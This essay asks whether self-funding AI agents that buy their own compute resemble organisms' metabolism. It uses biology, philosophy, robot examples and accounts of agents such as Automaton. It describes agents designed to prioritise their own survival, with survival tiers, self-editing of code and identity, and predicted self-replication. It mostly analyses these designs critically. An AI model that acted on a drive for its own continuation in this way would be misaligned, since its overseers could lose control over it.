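# Is buying compute with earned money an analogue of metabolism?

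## What the question asks and the account of life behind it

A self-funding agent is an AI agent that earns money, holds it in a balance and uses it to pay for the computing it runs on. For example, one might summarise legal documents for a small fee. Part of each fee pays for the next call to the language model that reads the next document and works out what to do after that. If customers stop coming, the balance falls, and when it reaches zero the model calls stop and the agent can no longer do anything. An animal that finds no food also stops functioning. The question is whether buying computation with earned money does for the agent what eating and metabolism do for the animal, or whether it only keeps an outside service switched on.

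The components for such agents already exist. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can hold cryptocurrency wallets and pay for outside services. Their builders like to describe them in terms of life. The description of Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program for running such agents, includes the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Bardo's *Economic Mortality*, a draft specification for trading agents known as Golems, goes further: "A Golem's USDC balance is its metabolism" (USDC is a digital token meant to hold the value of one dollar). This cannot be literally true, because a balance is an amount and metabolism is an activity. The claim worth testing is about the earning and spending, and what they keep going.

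Some researchers use the word "metabolism" more carefully. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on a "budget-based metabolism" but claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" for them. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, debits a "metabolic cost" from an agent's account every cycle and presents this as only the consumption side. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding only when its expected revenue covers its operating costs. The comparison with metabolism needs only the loop of earning and paying, whether or not the agent breaks even, since a starving animal still has a metabolism.

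The word "agent" covers several things in these descriptions. The *model weights* are the stored numbers of a trained model, which ordinary use does not change. *Inference* is running a trained model on an input to produce an output, and providers sell it by the token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) or by the hour. The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and makes its payments. In Conway Research's design, each turn begins with a prompt that contains the agent's identity, its credit balance and the conversation so far. The model's output selects an action and the harness carries it out. Someone who identifies the agent with its weights and someone who identifies it with the harness and its memory files may well reach opposite conclusions about what the money sustains.

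### Metabolism

Metabolism is the chemical activity by which an organism uses the matter and energy it takes in to build, repair and power itself. Biologists divide it into catabolism, which breaks down molecules and releases energy, and anabolism, which uses energy to assemble the organism's own proteins, fats and other large molecules. An organism therefore uses some of its food as fuel and some as material for its body. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes metabolism as a network of reactions that extracts both energy and building blocks from incoming resources and expels the rest as waste.

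The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998) points out in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that no biologist takes a creature's body for granted, because how living bodies come into existence and stay in repair is one of the main things biology has to explain. On her account, metabolism in the biologist's sense covers using energy to maintain the body as well as to behave. A machine that uses power only to move about matches only the behavioural part of this definition.

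The rebuilding is fast. In *Turnover and replication analysis by isotope labeling (TRAIL)*, Hasper, Welle and colleagues (2023) fed young adult mice for up to 32 days on food in which nearly all the nitrogen was a heavy isotope. New proteins therefore weighed more than old ones, and a mass spectrometer could tell them apart. The team measured how quickly the old copies disappeared through breakdown and cell division. The median half-life of a protein was 2.4 days in the liver and 5.7 days in the heart. At the liver's median rate, about one old copy in a thousand remains after 24 days. The mice's weight held steady while their proteins were replaced.

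The body also replaces whole cells, about 330 billion a day with a total mass of 80 grams, give or take 20, as Sender and Milo (2021) estimate in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*. But heart and brain cells may last a lifetime, according to the University of Virginia's *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021), although the components inside them still change. The body hardly replaces some molecules at all. Hasper and colleagues mention the crystallin proteins of the eye's lens, which misfold and clump over decades until they cause cataracts. Model weights stay the same during use, but this alone does not show that an agent has no metabolism, since a living body also contains parts that it does not replace. It would be stronger evidence if the payments renewed no part of the agent at all.

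### Self-production and closure

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the most influential account of what this activity achieves. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Varela defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where those components (i) keep regenerating the network and (ii) mark the system off as a distinct unit from its surroundings. A cell meets both conditions. Its enzymes drive the reactions that make more enzymes and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, and without it the reactions would gradually stop as their ingredients drifted away. A car factory meets neither condition, because the cars it produces don't rebuild the factory or form its boundary.

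Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis is both necessary and sufficient for life. In his 2011 essay *Living Ways of Sense Making*, the philosopher Evan Thompson agrees that it is necessary but denies that it is sufficient. He cites chemistry experiments in which researchers made vesicles, small bubbles with a membrane-like skin, that produce their own boundary and repair ruptures in it. These vesicles are autopoietic in a minimal sense, but they have no internal network of self-producing reactions, so Thompson concludes that they have no metabolism. They also cannot adjust how they interact with their surroundings the way a bacterium does. A system can therefore produce its own boundary without being alive, so a comparison that established only boundary production would leave much unproved.

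Autopoiesis concerns the production of components. Operational closure is the more abstract property behind it. In an operationally closed network, each process depends on others in the network and helps to enable others in it. The network can still take in matter and energy, because "closed" describes only the circle of dependence. Suppose an arrow from P to Q means that P helps to make Q possible. If A → B → C → A, the three processes form a closed network. If D also has an arrow to A, but no arrow leads from the network back to D, then the network relies on D but D is not a member of it.

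This gives a way to separate a *constituting process*, which is part of the system, from an *enabling condition*, which the system needs but which lies outside it. In a candle, the flame's heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off more heat. Because the flame both produces this heat and needs it, the heat is on the loop and helps to constitute the flame. The flame needs oxygen just as much, and soon goes out if the candle is covered with a glass, but it does not produce oxygen, so oxygen is an enabling condition. Whether something is part of a system therefore does not depend on how much the system needs it.

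Boden makes the same point about prostheses. A pacemaker may keep its owner alive, but the body neither built it nor maintains it, so by the standard of metabolism it is not part of the living body. In *OpenLife*, Masumori and colleagues come near this distinction from an engineering perspective when they write that their agents persist through "enabling relations" with budgets, platforms, human oversight and the recognition of other agents. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) applies the distinction to data centres, arguing that their energy use belongs to a support system and is not the model's metabolism.

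Something that starts outside an organism can become part of it. Bread on the table is clearly an enabling condition, but by next week some of its amino acids may be in the eater's muscles. So the outside origin of an agent's money, or of the inference it buys, cannot be what counts against the analogy with metabolism. A self-funding agent also has a loop: inference makes the work possible, the work brings in income, and the income pays for inference. An agent on a sponsor's account has no such loop, and this is a real difference between the two. But the loop leaves open whether its steps are processes that make up the agent or transactions between the agent and other parties, in which the provider does the computing and the customer supplies the money.

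### Why life comes with something at stake

Three thinkers supply most of the standards for judging whether buying compute with earned money is analogous to metabolism. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that even the simplest organism is always at risk of ceasing to exist, because it exists only by renewing itself. He called this condition "needful freedom" because the organism's form can outlast any particular matter, yet the organism must keep exchanging matter to exist.

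Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued that self-production alone cannot give a system purposes, and that life also requires adaptivity. Adaptivity is a system's ability to detect that it is approaching the point where it would cease to exist, and to change course. He gives equal weight to precariousness, which means that a system's component processes would run down if the network they belong to stopped sustaining them.

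Thompson combines these ideas in the phrase "living is sense-making in precarious conditions". An organism makes sense of its surroundings by treating them as good or bad for its own survival. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar because sugar is food for it.

All three authors treat an organism's existence as something it does. A cell that stops working eventually ceases to be a cell, whereas a stone does nothing to remain a stone and so has nothing to fail at. Because a cell's existence takes continuous work, events can help or hinder that work whether or not any observer cares about cells. In this sense a living thing has something at stake, which is why these authors begin with metabolism when they want to understand purpose and value. A critic can accept all of the biology and still reject the step from "would cease to exist" to "would be worse off".

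The makers of self-funding agents also want to derive stakes from the need to keep going. Bardo's specification cites Jonas for the idea that needful freedom gives an organism's decisions their weight, and applies it to decisions an agent makes as its balance shrinks. Masumori and colleagues treat an exhausted budget as operational death and hold that this makes persistence "normative", so that the agent's acts can go well or badly depending on whether they help it continue. If Jonas, Di Paolo and Thompson are right about where stakes come from, a rule that halts a program when its balance reaches zero is not enough to create them. The spending would have to sustain the processes that make up the agent.

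### What would make the analogy a good one

An analogy of this kind is good when the parts of one system relate to one another as the parts of the other do, even if the two systems are made of different materials. Schoolbooks compare an electric circuit to water in pipes, where pressure corresponds to voltage, flow to current, and a narrow stretch of pipe to a resistor. Current rises with voltage much as flow rises with pressure, so a student who understands pipes can predict something true about circuits. But the comparison fails when the line is cut, because water pours out of a cut pipe while the current in a cut wire stops. An analogy can hold for some relations and fail for others, and it is more useful to know which than to judge the whole analogy good or bad.

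Christopher Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, held that life is "a property of the organization of matter" and does not depend on which matter it is. Including a bank balance in the comparison requires some such premise. Boden, who quotes him, replies that metabolism in the biologist's sense requires a body that makes and maintains itself through interlocking biochemical processes, which no virtual creature has. One can accept her point and still judge the comparison by organization rather than material. If some relation in metabolism turns out to hold only among molecules, the comparison fails there because the agent lacks that relation, and its lack of carbon is not a further reason.

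The standard excludes analogies that hold too easily. A parking meter runs on money and stops when the money runs out, but nobody thinks it metabolises. Anything with a prepaid supply stops when the supply is gone. To be informative about agents in particular, the analogy must include the relations that distinguish an organism from a meter. Above all, an organism uses what it takes in to rebuild the parts that take it in, and those parts would decay without the rebuilding.

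An answer about metabolism does not by itself settle whether an agent is conscious. Thompson treats the inner life of the cell as a precursor of consciousness, which is weaker than saying that whatever metabolises is conscious. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* makes the much stronger claim that metabolic activity is the direct physical signature of a subject, so a system without it is not a subject. But that conclusion rests on idealism, the doctrine that mind is the basic reality and matter its appearance. Someone who rejects idealism and thinks that consciousness depends on how a system processes information can agree that the agent has no metabolism and still not know whether it has experiences. Inferring consciousness from the presence of metabolism is no safer. Yeast metabolises, and few people conclude from this that it is conscious.

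## How an agent earns money and pays for its own compute

Conway Research's Automaton is a useful case because its code is open and its builders say that it earns its own existence. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, complained that even a very capable model needs a person to log in, hand over a password or approve a payment before it can rent a server. Automaton removes the person from this step by giving the program a cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet is essentially a secret key, and any program that holds the key can sign transfers from the matching account without a bank or an identity check.

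### One cycle

When someone starts an Automaton for the first time, the harness generates the wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, the company's hosting service. The person supplies a name and a "genesis prompt", the opening instruction that tells the agent what to do. The program then runs in a loop.

When the agent that summarises legal documents receives an order, the harness wakes and builds the usual prompt, which also states the agent's survival tier, a mode that depends on its balance. The harness sends this prompt to a model running on a provider's machines. The model might output an instruction to open the customer's file. The harness then opens the file on the rented Linux machine and adds its contents to the next prompt. A second call to the model produces the summary, and the harness delivers it. The harness saves each turn in a database, and the loop sleeps when there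 is nothing left to do.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness stores whatever carries over in its files and describes the agent's whole situation in every prompt. While the agent sleeps, a background program called the "heartbeat" keeps checking the credit balance and the health of the machine. The agent buys little or no inference then, but it still owes rent for the machine.

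### One payment

Agents like this can buy services through x402, a payment protocol named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which has existed for decades but has rarely been used.

Suppose the agent needs a search of court records that costs one cent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how such a payment works. The harness sends an ordinary request, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The harness then signs an authorisation to transfer one cent in a stablecoin, usually USDC, and resends the request with the authorisation attached. A third party called a facilitator verifies the payment, settles it on a blockchain (the public ledger that records who owns the coins), and pays the ledger's transaction fee. The agent then gets its search results.

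The model never handles money in this sequence. It can output a purchase request, but the harness holds the key and signs it. Some purchases don't start with the model. Automaton, for example, pays for hosting and inference from prepaid credits, and the harness makes the first top-up automatically. This is consistent with the analogy with metabolism, since animals don't decide to digest their food either. But it means the loop of earning and paying belongs at least as much to the harness as to the model.

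An agent can also be the seller, by running a server that answers strangers' requests with code 402 ("payment required"). Product Hunt's *build or die*, a launch notice for a platform that hosts such agents, describes one that was set up to trade cryptocurrency. It could not find its funds at first, so it built a service to sell trading signals at $0.02 a call and emailed another agent to offer it. The episode cost $0.47, so the agent needed 24 sales to get its money back, but the notice does not mention any sales.

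### Survival tiers

Automaton's harness puts the agent in one of four survival tiers according to its credit balance:

- **Normal:** the harness calls a leading model and runs the heartbeat often.
- **Low compute:** it switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops tasks that are not essential.
- **Critical:** it keeps inference to a minimum while the agent looks for any source of income.
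- **Dead:** it stops the agent.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post signed by Tiphis, an agent on Conway Cloud, describes an agent that enters low-compute mode when its balance falls to one dollar and sends distress signals when it falls below ten cents. The post estimates that switching to smaller models cuts inference costs by about 90%.

It is less clear when an agent counts as dead. According to the project's own description, an agent dies when its balance is zero. According to a machine-made index of the code, it dies after an hour at zero, which would leave time for a late payment to rescue it. Under Bardo's specification for trading agents, shutdown begins earlier, when 5% of the credits remain. A reserve locked away at the start, by default 30 cents or 2% of the initial funding, whichever is larger, pays for closing the agent's trades and for a final report to its successors. Programmers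 chose all of these cut-offs and could have chosen others.

In the low-compute tier, the harness replaces the model that does all of the agent's reasoning, but the project still counts the result as the same agent. According to the project's documentation, the wallet "is its identity", and the agent keeps its wallet, memory and files after the switch. The nearest equivalent in an animal would be swapping its brain for a smaller one whenever food ran short. Someone who identifies the agent with its model's weights could say that the switch ends one agent and gives its wallet to a cheaper one.

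### The parts of the agent

At least seven things could count as parts of an Automaton. They differ a great deal in how often they change.

| Part | Does an ordinary cycle change it? | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | The developer trains a new version, or the harness switches to another model |
| Harness code | Usually not | The project's programmers publish updates, or the model's output directs an edit |
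| Memory database | Yes | The harness saves each turn |
| Identity file | Sometimes | The model's output directs a rewrite |
| Keys | No | The harness creates them at the first start |
| Rented machine | Its files change, its hardware does not | The hosting company repairs or replaces the hardware |
| Running process | Yes | The rented machine executes the harness code from moment to moment |

The identity file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's description of itself, which the model can revise at any time. The agent can also edit most of its own code while running. The harness logs every code edit, limits how often the agent can make them, and protects a few files from editing, including a short "constitution" whose first law forbids harming humans.

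Paying for compute doesn't by itself change any of these parts. Two cents buys one more call to the model, and the price is the same whether the output leads the harness to rewrite the identity file or just reports that there is no new mail. It is harder to determine whether any of these changes amounts to the agent producing its own parts than whether the changes happen.

### A worked budget

The figures in this example are invented. An agent has $20. Its machine costs $0.60 a day, and it makes 200 model calls a day at $0.02 each, so it spends $4.60 a day. It earns $3 a day. It therefore loses $1.60 a day and lasts 12.5 days. In general, if B is the balance, h the daily cost of hosting, n the number of calls, p the price of a call and r the daily income, then

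days left = B / (h + np − r)

as long as the agent spends more than it earns.

Now suppose the harness switches to a cheaper model and makes only 60 calls a day at $0.004 each. Spending falls to $0.84 a day. The cheaper model does less and worse work, so income also falls, to $1 a day. But the agent now gains $0.16 a day and can keep running indefinitely.

The invented prices are fairly realistic. Bardo's specification, which uses March 2026 prices, lists hosting at $0.10 to $0.50 a day, a call to a small model at $0.002 and a call to a medium one at $0.03.

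The margin in frugal mode is thin, and the agent would lose money again if its income dropped by 17 cents a day. It takes ten days of frugal running to pay for one day at full strength. If the harness switched to frugal mode whenever the balance fell below a dollar, the agent would run at full strength for almost twelve days and then hover around that threshold, repeatedly saving a few cents and spending them. This looks a little like an animal regulating its energy use, but whether it counts as adaptivity depends on more than these figures.

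Real budgets include more costs. Qu and colleagues add tools, transaction fees and retries, which are calls wasted on failed attempts. According to Bardo's specification, an agent that saves money by thinking less may also notice less about its market, make worse trades and so need to save even more. In the worked example, income would then keep falling instead of settling at $1 a day.

### The claim that paying is a way of living

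The idea of a program that earns money to keep itself running is older than language-model agents. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a program called StorJ that would sell file storage for bitcoin, rent its own servers with the proceeds and use any surplus to make copies of itself. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, called Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life because it can pay people to keep it alive. These people run the machines that maintain Bitcoin's ledger and receive new coins in return.

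Bitcoin, Merkle's example, issues the coins that pay for its upkeep. Its software runs on thousands of separate machines, with no prepaid account at a single hosting company. An Automaton, by contrast, has to obtain money it cannot issue and spend it with companies that could refuse its business. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent tied to one host stops when someone shuts that host down, whatever the agent's balance.

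Conway Research writes in its documentation that an agent which stops creating value runs out of compute and dies, adding, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." Computation does physically require electricity, but the agent stops at a zero balance because its hosting is prepaid, and a provider could instead let it run up a debt. Conway Research also writes that honest work which others pay for is the only path to survival, yet its documentation lists a command that lets the agent's creator add five dollars.

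*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, equates earning more than one spends with surviving, and predicts that agents will replicate and evolve. Its main example is an imaginary agent that spends $30 on model calls to finish a $40 freelance job. The essay concedes that agents cannot yet support themselves without supervision. None of these authors gives an argument for treating the loop of payments as metabolism. They assume that something which must pay to continue is alive, or close to it, but that description also fits a business that has to pay rent.

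### Whether such agents cover their costs

Good evidence that an agent can support itself would be a complete account, over several months, of what it earned and what it cost, including any server bill its operator paid separately. Such accounts are rare. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only "limited evidence" that agents can support themselves over long periods, and no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and cost. Income figures alone can mislead. One agent they mention published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but whether it made a profit depends on what the posts cost to write.

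The best measurements concern the market in which agents are supposed to trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days ending in June 2026. They counted about 137 million payments worth $44 million. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or moved around a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them. The remaining 15% might be independent trade. The independent part was worth between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the protocol's main catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount that the researchers could not show to be manufactured.

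The catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but these had only 811 distinct payment recipients between them. Of those recipients, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. The median among those 624 was $3.96 in total earnings. At the hosting price in the worked example, that would pay for less than a week of rent and no inference. Ling and colleagues did not establish which sellers were self-funding agents, and agents can earn money elsewhere, so their results show only that this market was a poor source of income.

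Records of individual agents come mostly from their operators or from the agents' own posts, and nobody seems to have audited them, so they should count as weak evidence. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* is an appeal for funding by an operator in Poland who gave an agent 21.5 USDC in August 2026. After a month the agent's wallet held 22.61 USDC, a gain of 1.11 USDC. The operator estimated that the server cost about $10 a day, or some $300 for the month, about 270 times what the agent earned (the appeal's figure of 125 times does not fit its other numbers). The agent made 50 submissions for bounties, which are advertised rewards for completing a task, and won first place twice. All its income came from bounties posted by humans, and it sold nothing. The operator admits that one agent cannot show whether agents in general are unable to earn a living or this one was not good enough.

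The operator in this case had told the agent to pay for itself. The agent's wallet grew, but the agent did not pay its server bill, so someone else must have been paying it, and the agent's earnings did not keep it running.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by an agent called samiopenlife, describes a similar pattern. The agent calls its budget of $30 a day "the minimum viable metabolism". It earned the $50 from a single contract in the second week. After that, two publishing platforms closed its accounts and a job market rejected all its bids. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it may be the agent's allowance rather than a metered bill. Even if the true cost was half as much, income covered less than 5% of it.

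The platform build or die lists 66 stopped agents in *The Graveyard* and says that they stopped when their deposits ran out. But of the first twenty entries, six are labelled "budget exhausted", five are labelled "user killed", and nine give no cause. One of the agents whose budget ran out had run for 950 cycles without anyone calling its service. The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it omits agents that are still running. A long run also wouldn't prove that an agent was earning money. Bardo's specification estimates that an agent with $500 and low running costs could last for years on its deposit, and adds two other causes of death partly for this reason.

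Some agents reportedly succeed, but the evidence is thin. The *agent economy report*, a web page that ranks such agents, says that one has real customers who pay for trading signals, while most others have less than $100 and spend $0.30 to $1 a day. Fortune Cat, the agent behind the post by Tiphis, lists several ways of earning that "actually work" and reports a balance of about $7.61, but gives no figure for income. Wen said in February 2026 that thousands of Automatons were running. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. According to TBPN Digest, he was deliberately vague about which ways of making money were working, since a trader with a profitable method has reason to keep it quiet.

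That reason is fair, so a few profitable agents could exist without leaving a public record. Models also improved quickly during 2026, so the failures of the spring are a poor guide to what agents will earn in a year. But so far there is no well-documented case of an agent paying all its own costs for months. The agents with detailed records ran mainly on money from their operators.

This counts against the claim that they earn their existence, but it counts less against the analogy with metabolism. A chick in the egg lives on food the hen supplied, and it still metabolises, because it turns that food into its own tissue.

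## Money compared with stored energy: three senses of metabolism

The chick metabolises in the full biological sense, but people also use the word more loosely. In her 1998 report, Boden separated three senses of it to work out whether a creature that exists only inside a computer could be alive. Her distinctions also help with self-funding agents, since an agent can meet a weak sense of the word without meeting a stronger one.

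In the weakest sense, to metabolise is to depend on energy for one's existence. Tom Ray wrote a program in which strings of computer code copy themselves and compete for memory. He described a later version, which ran on a network of computers, as an experiment in creating new forms of life. The strings depend on energy as completely as any animal does, because they vanish if someone unplugs the computers. But an active volcano would not exist without its energy either, so this sense does little to distinguish living things from non-living ones.

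In a stronger sense, metabolism also requires each individual to have its own finite store of energy. The individual collects or receives this energy, spends it on its activities, and dies when it has none left and can't get more. A robot with a battery can qualify. Many simulated animals also seem to qualify, since their energy level rises when they eat or rest and falls when they fight or look for food. Some programs keep separate amounts for separate drives, so a creature can have energy left for mating but none for fighting. Boden excludes these animals because their energy levels are only numbers, and the electricity that runs the simulation comes from the wall socket whatever those numbers are.

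In the strongest sense, the biologist's, an organism also budgets energy for building and maintaining its body. Boden argues that this requires a network of interlocking chemical processes. An organism can't create matter from nothing, so it must synthesise its own molecules from what it takes in. Its structure tends towards disorder, so it must keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. Fresh energy is not always available, so an organism that can store some has a great advantage. Storing and releasing energy require further reactions, which are likely to leave waste that the organism must neutralise or expel.

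No virtual creature passes this test. Boden's example is the computer game *Creatures*, whose pets have a simulated body chemistry of 255 substances, with reactions that stand for digestion, poisoning and immunity. She calls it a crude model of metabolism and points out that it contains no actual glucose. Battery-powered robots also fail the test. The 1998 report allows that a future robot might pass if it were based on some unfamiliar chemistry, perhaps even one without carbon. The abstract of the version Boden published in 1999 excludes non-biochemical robots outright.

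### Is the balance a store of energy?

A self-funding agent meets the weakest sense of metabolism simply because the computers it runs on use electricity. An agent whose sponsor pays all its bills also meets it, so earning and spending money makes no difference here.

The agent collects money, spends it and stops running when its balance reaches zero. For the sense of metabolism that requires a store, the only doubt is therefore whether the balance is a real store or a notional one, like the energy level of a simulated animal.

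There is a good case for calling the agent's dependence on its balance real. When a simulated rat starves, its energy level reaches zero and the program stops moving it, but the computer may draw much the same power as before while it simulates the other rats. When an agent's balance runs out, processors in a data centre stop doing its work, so the balance controls how much physical computation is done for the agent. A programmer can also restore the rat's energy by changing one number in the program, whereas an agent cannot restore its balance by editing its own files, because the blockchain and the hosting company keep the records that count.

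The case for calling the balance notional is that it contains no energy. It is a ledger entry that buys computation only because a provider honours it. If the provider closes the account, a full balance buys nothing there, and if the provider extends credit, the agent can keep running with a balance below zero. A charged battery will turn a motor regardless of its owner's standing with the electricity company. The amount of computation a balance buys also depends on prices, whereas the energy in a battery doesn't. At two cents a call, $20 buys 1,000 model calls, and at 0.4 cents it buys 5,000. A provider can therefore change how long the agent will last by changing the price, without touching its balance.

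Boden would probably take this second view. Her examples of things that fall short of metabolism include a program that assigns "notional" parcels of computer power to its different functions, and an agent that spends money on compute buys something close to such a parcel. But Boden's program divides up a supply that it gets anyway, while the agent's supply depends on its balance.

The two answers are compatible because they concern different things. The balance has real effects, but it is a claim on energy that other people hold rather than a store of energy. A meal voucher can determine whether its owner eats lunch, but it is not part of the body's energy reserves, as fat is. If the definition were loosened to accept a claim on energy, the agent would meet it, but so would any company with savings.

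### Money and ATP

Biologists call the molecule ATP (adenosine triphosphate) the cell's energy "currency", and the metaphor has a sound basis. Boden explains that organisms convert energy from outside into a substance that can power many different internal processes, and that life on Earth uses only three such convertible currencies, one of which is ATP. An agent's dollars are similarly versatile, because the same balance pays for hosting, model calls and searches. But the two currencies differ in how they get their value, where they go, what does the work and who makes them, with each difference larger than the last.

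An animal cell makes most of its ATP in its mitochondria. The breakdown of food supplies electrons, and their passage along a chain of proteins drives protons across a membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme, ATP synthase, and turn part of it. This rotation drives the enzyme to attach a third phosphate group to ADP, which makes ATP. Some of the energy in the food therefore reaches the ATP by an unbroken physical route. An agent's balance, by contrast, goes up when someone transfers money to it. The agent's work may be the reason for the transfer, but it doesn't transfer any energy to the money. One customer might pay ten cents for a summary and another nothing for the same text, and the agent's creator can add money when the agent has done no work.

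A cell uses its ATP internally. In muscle, the protein myosin binds ATP, splits off a phosphate and changes shape, which pulls on a neighbouring filament. Other proteins use ATP to pump ions through membranes or to prepare amino acids for building new proteins. An agent spends its money on outside companies. No money changes hands between its own parts when the harness saves a turn to the database or the model reads a file from memory. Money is a medium of exchange between parties, whereas ATP is mostly used by the cell that made it. A wolf that eats a rabbit makes its own ATP with energy from the digested food, rather than using the rabbit's ATP.

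Splitting ATP supplies the energy that moves the myosin. This reaction can do work because the cell keeps ATP far more plentiful, relative to ADP, than it would be at equilibrium. A defender of the comparison could reply that ATP, like money, is therefore valuable only in the right surroundings. ATP also needs proteins that bind it, and a provider's billing software accepts payments about as automatically as an enzyme binds a molecule. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks money's effects are unreal because they depend on social acceptance, but it leaves out where the energy comes from. When an agent pays two cents for a model call, the energy in the processor comes from the electricity grid, not the payment, and the call would use just as much if it were free. In this respect money is more like adrenaline, which prompts the liver to release sugar into the blood but does not supply the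 energy in the sugar.

The metaphor fails most seriously because an agent can't make its own currency or reuse it after spending it, as a cell does with ATP. A cell makes its own ATP, along with the enzymes that charge it and the proteins that use it. When the cell splits an ATP molecule, the resulting ADP stays inside and is charged again. An adult human uses tens of kilograms of ATP a day but holds well under one kilogram at any moment, because the body recharges the same molecules hundreds of times. An agent can't issue USDC, and a dollar it spends goes to the provider and then circulates through the wider economy, so the agent needs another dollar from another customer.

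ATP is also the wrong counterpart for a bank balance, because cells store so little of it that most would run out within minutes if they stopped regenerating it. A balance that can keep an agent going for twelve days is closer to body fat, which an animal builds up when food is plentiful and draws on when it is scarce. But unlike money, fat contains energy, and the body makes it for itself, as it does ATP.

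### Machines with stores and bodies of their own

Several robots come closer to metabolism than a self-funding agent does. The oldest are the "tortoises" of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol who showed the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists their parts as two sensors, two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes) and two motors, powered by a six-volt battery. A tortoise steered towards moderate light and swerved away from bright light. Its hutch contained a bright lamp and a battery charger. When the battery was full, the lamp repelled the tortoise. As the charge fell, the tortoise swerved away only from brighter light, until the lamp attracted it.

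Elsie could reach its charger, but it is less clear how reliably it did so when it needed to. A long-exposure photograph, in which a candle on Elsie's back traces its route, shows the robot finding and entering the hutch. A newsreel from about 1950 claimed that Elsie ran home to recharge when its batteries began to fail, but Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), concludes from the film that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for that scene to produce a straight path.

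The tortoise's battery was nevertheless a real store of energy. Its state directly changed the robot's response to light, whereas an agent enters a survival tier because its harness reads a number and applies a programmer's rule. Walter also notes that the robot has to carry all its power, so there is a best size of battery for a given body and motor. A larger battery lasts longer but takes more energy to move, and an animal likewise uses energy to carry its fat. An agent with $2,000 carries no more weight than one with $2. By Boden's account, robots like the tortoises could count as alive in the sense that requires a store of energy. They do not meet the sense that requires using energy to build and maintain a body, because people built and repaired the tortoises, and the battery did nothing to maintain their wheels or wiring.

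The EcoBots, from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and its predecessor, got their energy from food. EcoBot-II ran on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons. The electrons flow through a circuit, while hydrogen ions cross a membrane and combine with oxygen to form water. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) reports that EcoBot-II ran for 12 days in endurance tests, with dead insects as its intended fuel. *English University Creates Microbial Fuel Cell Robot* (Shepard, 2004) says it weighed one kilogram and moved at 30 centimetres an hour. The robot stored electricity until it had enough for an action, then performed it.

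Its successor, EcoBot-III, also collected its own food and water and got rid of its waste. Scientific American explains that the microbes would otherwise have poisoned themselves with their own waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues report that the robot ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure.

The metabolism inside an EcoBot belongs to its bacteria. They use some of the food to grow and divide, and the robot gets an electric current. In *EcoBot-II*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues call this a primitive form of artificial symbiosis, which seems right. A cow also relies on microbes to digest its food, but it builds muscle and milk from the products. EcoBot-III could not turn sludge into replacement parts, so feeding it more could not have repaired it.

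The bacteria in EcoBot-III live on the food that the robot gathers, so they and the robot depend on each other. Like the bacteria, the agent's provider converts something the machine has obtained into power it can use, but a hosting company is hardly affected when one agent stops paying.

Ignoring these distinctions can lead to odd proposals. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) raises the concern that machines might acquire the independent agency of organisms, which make the compounds their own metabolism needs. As a safeguard, it proposes restricting machines from seeking energy directly from their environment, which it equates with "autocatalysis", or self-production. The two are different, since EcoBot-II took energy from flies but produced none of its own parts. The rule would apply to a slow robot that eats insects but miss a self-funding agent, which gets its electricity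 through a company's data centre.

The robots in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) come closest to building a body. The paper's first condition for the term is that the robot must grow without active physical help from outside, except from robots with the same components. The second is that it may receive only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts. A self-funding agent would have trouble meeting the first condition, because it needs a provider's machines for every model call.

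The building block, the Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. Six links started separately on a sloping course. Three joined into a triangle and three into a star. The triangle and star then combined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a ten-degree slope. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36.

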